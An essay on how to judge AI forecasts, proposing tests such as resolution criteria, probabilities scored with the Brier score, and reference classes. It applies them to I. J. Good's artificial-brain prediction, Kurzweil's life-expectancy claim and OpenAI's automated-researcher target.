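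The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel that gives much later dates for AGI. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports a median of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. It uses a demanding definition, under which AI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The dates also assume that AGI arrives before 2100, in the sense that most of the panel will agree it exists, and the panel's median probability for that is 80%. The experts' answers therefore imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (half of 80%), and the date by which they think it more likely than not is after 2050.

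The same institute says in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) that recent results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress on AI tests. This is a reason to move the 2050 date for AGI earlier if the experts arrived at it by expecting test scores to rise slowly, but not if they expected that AI with high scores would still be unable to do much of a professional's work.

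### Better machines, ordinary businesses

In November 2026 the writer Richard Hanania distinguished the prediction that AI will get much better very fast from the prediction that it will transform the world. People often treat the two as one. He thinks those who made the first have clearly been right, which makes the lack of disruption, whether economic growth or job losses, more puzzling.

The adoption figures support him. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (August 2026) reports that the share of American firms using AI rose from about 18% in November 2025 to 22% in July 2026. At that rate of half a percentage point a month, half of all firms would be using AI in early 2031. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) reports that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were extending their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year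 earlier. The share of respondents who saw any effect on profit stayed at 37%.

These measures could miss a lot of change. A firm where one clerk drafts letters with a chatbot counts the same as one that has rebuilt its business around AI, so the share of firms using AI can rise slowly while use within each firm grows quickly. Competition may also force firms to pass their gains to customers as lower prices, which would leave profits flat. Customers are paying tens of billions of dollars for AI, and that growth in revenue is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI is useless. But revenue is clearer evidence of demand than of benefit, because firms can spend heavily on a tool before it pays off.

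Slow adoption supports both Brooks, whose best predictions were about how long technologies take to spread, and Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison of AI with electricity. Some people now predict AI's capabilities and its impact separately. Among the forecasts Taylor collected, Matthew Barnett says *AI 2027* will look roughly correct "based on vibes" until around 2029. But he does not expect American economic growth to exceed 15% in any year up to then, or the share of people in the labour force to fall by more than half.

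## Tests that separate disciplined speculation from hype

Graders could score the forecasts from Brooks, *AI 2027* and the survey panels because each one set out in writing what was expected and when. A reader of a new forecast can't wait for its deadline, but can check at once whether anybody will be able to grade it. Six tests help. The reader asks whether the forecaster has defined the outcome, given a probability or a range of dates, explained what would bring the outcome about, compared it with similar past cases, named something that would change their mind, and published a review of their earlier mistakes. Promoters tend to do badly on these tests, since they gain little by making a claim easy to refute. Careful forecasters can also fail some of them, and every test can mislead.

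### What counts as success

If a forecast has no resolution criterion, people can reinterpret it once they know what happened. In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere reports that a colleague knew of at least five working definitions of "human-level AGI".

Even a question that sounds exact can require judgment to answer. Forecasters often ask how much computing a dollar will buy. Sempere imagines an AI company that raises $1 billion from a chip maker and a software company, then pays those two companies $1 billion for chips and data centres. The company's real spending is hard to determine. Graders must also decide whether multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a third counts as one operation or two, which can double the answer.

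A criterion can also be exact but measure the wrong thing. A forecaster who asked what share of a concert hall's work machines would take over would have missed the portable music player, which gave people another way to hear music without automating any of that work. As a partial remedy, Sempere suggests asking several overlapping questions about a subject and combining the answers into an index. This takes more work, and some ideas, such as "disempowering humanity", stay vague whatever the forecaster does.

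### Probabilities and the Brier score

When a forecast states a probability, readers know how far to rely on it and graders can penalise overconfidence. The Brier score, which counted so heavily against Kahn and Wiener, penalises overconfidence by squaring the gap between the probability and the outcome. If an event fails to happen, a forecaster who gave it 90% gets a penalty of 0.81, and one who gave it 60% gets 0.36.

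Squaring the gap gives forecasters a reason to be honest. Suppose someone believes that an event has a 70% chance and announces a probability f. The penalty they should expect is:

0.7 × (1 − f)² + 0.3 × f²

Suppose a forecaster believes an event is 70% likely, and the penalty is the square of the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The expected penalty is lowest, at 0.21, when the forecaster states 70%. Stating 100% raises it to 0.30, and stating 50% raises it to 0.25. If graders didn't square the gap, the same forecaster would expect a penalty of 0.42 for stating 70% and only 0.30 for stating 100%, so the scoring would reward exaggeration.

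A range of dates works just as well if the forecaster says how likely the true date is to fall inside it. But a range can be too wide to be useful, as with McCarthy's "four to four hundred years", which runs from 1974 to 2370 if counted from 1970.

Scores mislead most when the event is rare. Sempere considers a catastrophe with a 2% chance of happening. If that chance applies every year, a forecaster who correctly says 2% gets a Brier penalty of 0.0004 in each quiet year, while one who says 0% gets no penalty. The chance of twenty quiet years in a row is 67%, so after two decades the worse forecaster will probably have the better record. In a year when the catastrophe happens, their penalties are 0.96 and 1, which are nearly the same. A good score earned by predicting that nothing unusual will happen is therefore weak evidence of what the forecaster knows about unusual events.

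### Mechanisms and detailed stories

A forecaster who extends a curve should be able to explain what keeps it going. Dan Luu, the software engineer who scored the futurists on Wikipedia's list, gives an example from computer chips. For a short time chips improved faster than Moore's law, and Kurzweil concluded from the shape of the curve that the growth itself was speeding up. Luu recalls that the spurt came from chip companies racing to beat an industry roadmap, and that engineers knew this and widely expected it to end. Lecturers even discussed the coming limits in undergraduate classes.

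The danger of a mechanism is that it can turn into a story. Details make a story easier to believe, yet each one is another thing that has to come true. Suppose a forecast needs five steps, and each has an 80% chance once the steps before it have happened. The chance of the whole sequence is:

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33

A story with five steps can be unlikely as a whole even when each step is likely. *AI 2027* has far more than five steps. A film plot is an even worse forecast, because its writer chose the steps to entertain.

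Sceptics can underestimate the chance of AGI by treating the steps towards it as independent. Suppose that AGI by a certain date requires money, chips, electricity, better training methods and systems that can do research. A sceptic who gives each a 50% chance and multiplies them gets 3%. But companies that have raised the money will find it easier to buy the chips and electricity. If the first step has a 50% chance and each later one has a 90% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the overall chance is 33%, about ten times as high.

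A sceptic can make a forecast look as unlikely as they like by splitting it into more steps and multiplying their probabilities. In 1961 someone could have divided a Moon landing into twenty uncertain steps, given each a 50% chance, and concluded that the overall chance was about one in a million. Multiplying also assumes that there is only one route to the outcome. If there are three independent routes, each with a 33% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 70%. Readers should therefore check whether each probability assumes the earlier steps succeeded, and whether the outcome could come about in another way.

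### Past cases, warning signs and old mistakes

Comparing a case with a reference class of similar past cases corrects for the feeling that one's own case is special. Sempere gives the example of someone thinking of founding a start-up, who could look at how often start-ups succeed, how often new businesses of any kind do, how friends' companies have fared, and how often their own plans work out. These comparisons may give very different answers, so a forecaster who uses only one can choose the answer by choosing the comparison. Past cases also offer few precedents for anything new. Sempere suspects that people who get good at short-range forecasts learn to expect slower change than they first would, a habit that could fail them over decades.

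Forecasters who say in advance what would change their minds find it harder to explain the evidence away later. Sempere complains that some people's views about AI can't be tested until, on their theory, AI turns on humanity and everyone dies. These people often lack short-term expectations firm enough to bet on. In late 2021 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, held debates about the future of AI, but these did not lead to a string of $100,000 bets.

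A theory can be true even if its supporters refuse to bet on it, because a true theory might predict very few early signs. But their refusal leaves other people with no way to learn whether it is true. A badly chosen sign can also mislead. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was so uncertain that anyone who had promised to change their mind after one such measurement might have been responding to chance.

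Luu found that poor predictors rarely examined their old mistakes seriously. Instead, they used a few successes, or statements that sounded a little like successes, to promote their next predictions. Tetlock is a good example of someone who did revisit an earlier position. In 2015 he wrote that there was no evidence that anyone could forecast politics or economics ten years ahead, beyond the obvious and the occasional lucky hit. He later published the study in which 25-year forecasts of slow-moving events did better than simple rules.

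Forecasters who review their own work choose which predictions to count and how strictly to grade them, as Brooks's treatment of driverless taxis showed. Newcomers have no old forecasts to review, but that is no reason to think they are wrong.

### Good's artificial brain

The mathematician I. J. Good gave a lecture at an IBM laboratory in December 1958 and published it the following June as *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959). He thought it was "odds on", meaning more likely than not, that someone would build a "really useful" artificial brain within the next hundred years. If so, he guessed that it would take 20 years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", which gives a range of 1972 to 1989 when counted from 1959.

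This was more careful than anything Simon or Minsky said at the time. Multiplying and dividing an estimate suits a waiting time, because the wait can turn out far longer than expected but can't be less than zero. Good also treated when the machine would come separately from whether it would come at all.

Good's forecast was wrong, judged by the rest of his lecture. He expected a machine costing perhaps $100 million to design a better one, which would set off an "explosion" in which machines took over all the problems of science and people no longer had to work. Such a change would have been obvious, and it had not happened by 1989. Taken alone, the forecast could be called correct by a generous grader, because Good did not say what would count as "really useful" and the expert system R1 was saving its owner millions of dollars a year by 1986, inside his range.

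He gave no probability for his range either, but assumed figures can show roughly how much his "if" mattered. Suppose "odds on" meant 60%, and Good was 90% sure that a brain built within the century would exist by 1989. His overall probability for 1989 was then 54% (0.6 × 0.9), and the failed prediction earns a Brier penalty of 0.29. Without the "if", his probability would have been 90% and the penalty 0.81.

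On the same assumptions, the narrow range also left only 6% for the seventy years after 1989, against 40% for no artificial brain within the century. Once 1989 had passed without an artificial brain, a consistent forecaster would have put the chance of one by 2059 at only 13% (0.06 / 0.46). A forecaster whose range is that narrow has to conclude, when it fails, that the machine will probably not come at all, even though it is more likely that the range was too narrow.

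Good gave reasons on both sides. The size of the human cortex, about five billion neurons by the estimate he used, counted against him. In his favour, electronic parts might be a million times as fast as neurons within ten years, and engineers could choose designs intelligently, whereas evolution was "wasteful and blind". The arguments in his favour are reasons to think an artificial brain is possible, but like exploratory engineering they don't supply a date, and nothing in the lecture connects them to the figure of twenty years. Good was open about how little was known. The lecture was largely about the perceptron, an early neural network, and he told his audience that its inventor, Frank Rosenblatt, seemed to have withdrawn all his theorems about it.

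He compared the task with evolution and with making life from chemicals, but not with earlier engineering projects or predictions. He also didn't name a sign that would change his mind, and his theory made one hard to find. He thought a mechanical brain would probably be of little use until it was near a critical size, after which many excellent ones would follow quickly. If so, years without a useful machine would be weak evidence of how close one was.

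Muehlhauser (2016) traced how Good revised his dates. In 1962 Good guessed 1978, with no range, and a cost of about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. In 1965 he thought it more probable than not that a machine far more intelligent than any person would exist within the century. By 1970 he expected it in about 1994, ten years either way. Between 1959 and 1970 his central date moved from 1979 to 1994, so the remaining wait grew from 20 years to 24. The range was about as narrow as before in proportion to the wait. None of the statements that Muehlhauser quotes explains why the earlier dates had been too soon.

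### Kurzweil's extra years of life

The second forecast comes from Kurzweil's essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001). He wrote that people had added a few days a year to the human lifespan in the eighteenth century and a couple of weeks a year in the nineteenth, and were now adding "almost a half a year every year". He predicted that they would be "adding more than a year every year within ten years".

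A gain in life expectancy of one year per year is an important threshold. A person who expects to live another 40 years will normally expect about 39 a year later. If medicine adds more than a year in the meantime, that person has more than 40 left, and the expected date of death keeps moving away. Luu therefore treats the prediction as a forecast of unlimited life expectancy by 2011.

Kurzweil defined his outcome better than Good did, since he gave a deadline and chose something that statisticians measure. His wording is still ambiguous, because life expectancy can mean the expected lifespan of a newborn or the years an adult has left. Luu takes him to mean the years left, based on a later clarification, but the forecast was wrong on either reading.

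Kurzweil's starting figure of half a year was also wrong. Luu puts the annual gain in US life expectancy at about 0.2 years, or 0.1 in groups that already lived longer, and the worldwide gain at 0.3. Kurzweil needed the annual gain to double in ten years, from half a year to a full year. Even if we accept the rest of his forecast, a gain that starts at 0.2 and doubles every ten years would take about 23 years to reach one, which moves the date from 2011 to 2024. Starting from 0.1, it would take about 33 years, which moves the date to 2034.

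Luu does not accept the rest of Kurzweil's argument. Since 1950, life expectancy has risen roughly in a straight line and then more slowly, so the annual gain has not grown. Kurzweil liked to plot growth curves for other subjects, but here he used three figures from three centuries and left out the recent data that would have shown this.

He would also have had reason for caution if he had used a better reference class. Much of the worldwide gain in life expectancy came from populations catching up as they reduced the causes of early death. Preventing a child's death adds decades to one life and raises the average, but it doesn't help an old person live longer. Groups that already lived long were the best guide to what would happen after the easy gains, and their life expectancy was rising most slowly.

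Kurzweil named causes, including genomics, new ways of designing drugs and the cloning of a patient's own tissues. He did not estimate how many years any of them would add, so a reader could not check whether together they came to one year per year. He gave no probability or range. His general theory also made it hard to count any slowdown against him, because he held that when one technology levels off, another will take over.

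By 2016, Kurzweil expected to cross the threshold in 2029, 18 years later than he had predicted 15 years before. Luu says that Kurzweil often pushes a date back by more than a year per year while keeping the same method. Good's date had moved even faster, so a receding date isn't enough to tell a careless forecaster from a careful one. But Good presented his date as a guess and gave reasons against it, whereas Kurzweil told most of his readers that they were likely to live to see the singularity.

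### OpenAI's automated researcher

The third forecast is still open. In October 2025 Sam Altman said that OpenAI aimed to have an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* (2025) quotes him as adding that "we may totally fail at this goal". Asked when AGI would arrive, he said that the term had become overloaded. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed*, he preferred to build the automated researcher and "define what that means".

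An automated researcher is easier to define than AGI, but OpenAI has described it in different ways. In June, Altman and Pachocki (2026) wrote in *Built for broad benefit* that by March 2028 the company "may have a significant fraction" of its research done by AI systems working with its own researchers. In September OpenAI was again aiming for "an automated AI researcher", this time under human supervision. If AI does 40% of the research in March 2028 while people still choose every project, the company will have met the June version and arguably missed the original one.

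Graders will also find it hard to decide who did the research. Infobae reports that one researcher who worked on GPT-6.2 Astra called the main idea his own, but said it began to work well only after Codex, the company's coding assistant, suggested a change.

On 6 September 2026, for example, OpenAI announced that it had met its intern goal "according to our measurements". It defined an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI reported in the same post that over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. This is compatible with the definition, which allows human direction and sets no required success rate.

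A stricter grader, who expected an intern to finish most three-day tasks alone, would have marked the goal as missed. Fitting METR's curve to the success rates OpenAI reported for October and extending it to a three-day task (24 working hours) gives a success rate of about 17%. This estimate is rough because it goes well beyond the data. OpenAI both wrote the definition and did the grading, so its announcement is better evidence that it made progress than that it met the goal.

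OpenAI has given no probability of meeting its March 2028 target. A target doesn't need one, since a company may sensibly aim for something it has only a 20% chance of achieving. Readers who treat the target as a forecast assume a confidence that Altman disclaimed.

The mechanism is the strongest part of the claim, because OpenAI's systems already do some of the work and the company publishes figures on how much. The median researcher's daily use of coding agents, valued at list prices, rose from over $600 in mid-August to $2,400 in October. But spending measures how much researchers use the agents, not what they discover with them. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* makes the same point about the company's other measures of research activity. The agents' success rates also ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the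 software that runs finished models. OpenAI itself expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the bottleneck, and in August high-level planning was still a minimal part of what its agents produced.

OpenAI offers no reference class for its March 2028 target, and a reader can get almost any estimate of its chances by choosing among the obvious candidates. Executives' promises about self-driving cars and Musk's predictions mostly missed their deadlines, but by its own grading OpenAI met its one earlier target of this type. Together, these records don't support treating the March 2028 target as nearly certain.

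OpenAI also hasn't said what would make it give up the date, but outsiders can use its figures to choose a result that would count against it. On tasks of four to eight hours, the success rate rose from 13% in March to 35% in October, which means the odds of success grew 3.6-fold in seven months. If the odds keep growing at that rate, the success rate will reach 66% in May 2027 and 87% in December 2027. A rate near 40% in May would suggest that progress was falling behind the target, provided that researchers were still giving the models similar tasks.

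A forecast may miss its date because a developer chose to slow down, even if the technology had not stalled. OpenAI has promised to slow or stop development that it cannot make safe. In the week after it imposed new restrictions on Astra in August, the computing power it used for training experiments with models of that class fell by 59%. A better forecast would give one date that assumes no such interruptions and another that allows for them.

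OpenAI reviews its own record fairly well, since its reports include the high intervention rate and the weak results on some tasks. But it lacks an independent grader. It could fix that by publishing a definition of the automated researcher now and letting an organisation such as METR judge the result in 2028.

### Questions that resist precision

Sempere doubts that forecasting suits the questions people most want answered about AI. Whether AI "goes well" depends on whether one compares the result with extinction or with the best future humanity could have had. Nobody can settle whether AI will permanently disempower humanity until it is too late to use the answer.

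Rewards for accuracy can also fail on such questions. If a tournament offers a cash prize for predicting whether AI will bring unimaginable wealth, people have a reason to say no, because the prize is worth little if the answer is yes. Warnings have a different problem, because people may act on them. If a forecaster gives a disaster a 30% chance, and a government responds with measures that prevent it, the forecaster gets a Brier score of 0.09. A rival who said 5% gets 0.0025, which is better because lower scores mean greater accuracy, although the warning may be the reason nothing happened. The forecaster could have given the chance of disaster if nobody acted, but no one could score that forecast once the government had acted.

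Sempere considers some ways around this. One is to trust the forecasters with the best records on short-term questions about AI. He calls this a "Faustian bargain", because skill at predicting months ahead may not carry over to decades. Good short-range forecasters also disagree with one another: Sempere's group, Samotsvety, expects more change from AI than the forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's study of threats to humanity. Another approach is to ask people to predict what a second group of forecasters will say in a year, which gives quick feedback, but only about opinions.

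Sempere worries most that nobody may have thought of the right answer. Most observers, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, failed to foresee the rise of language models. A forecaster who had carefully divided probability among the possibilities people were discussing would have given none to what happened. Sempere still thinks switching to scenario planning would be a mistake, because it may assume even more about the future and offer no way to notice that every scenario was wrong.

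He is right that some questions will never pass all six tests, but this excuses fewer vague claims than it might seem to. Someone who announces that AGI will arrive by 2028 has given a date and can say what would count as AGI. Someone who warns of a catastrophe may lack a useful resolution criterion, but can still give a rough probability, explain how the catastrophe would happen and say what they expect to see in the next two years.

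The tests pick out claims that people can check and correct, but a forecast can pass them and still be false, or fail them and be true. Good stated his range and his doubts, and by 1989 anyone could see that the range had been too early and too narrow. Nick Bostrom suggested in 2006 that people should consider the possibility of intelligent machines within fifty years. His suggestion looks far-sighted today, but it had no probability or resolution criterion, so nobody will ever be able to show that it was wrong.
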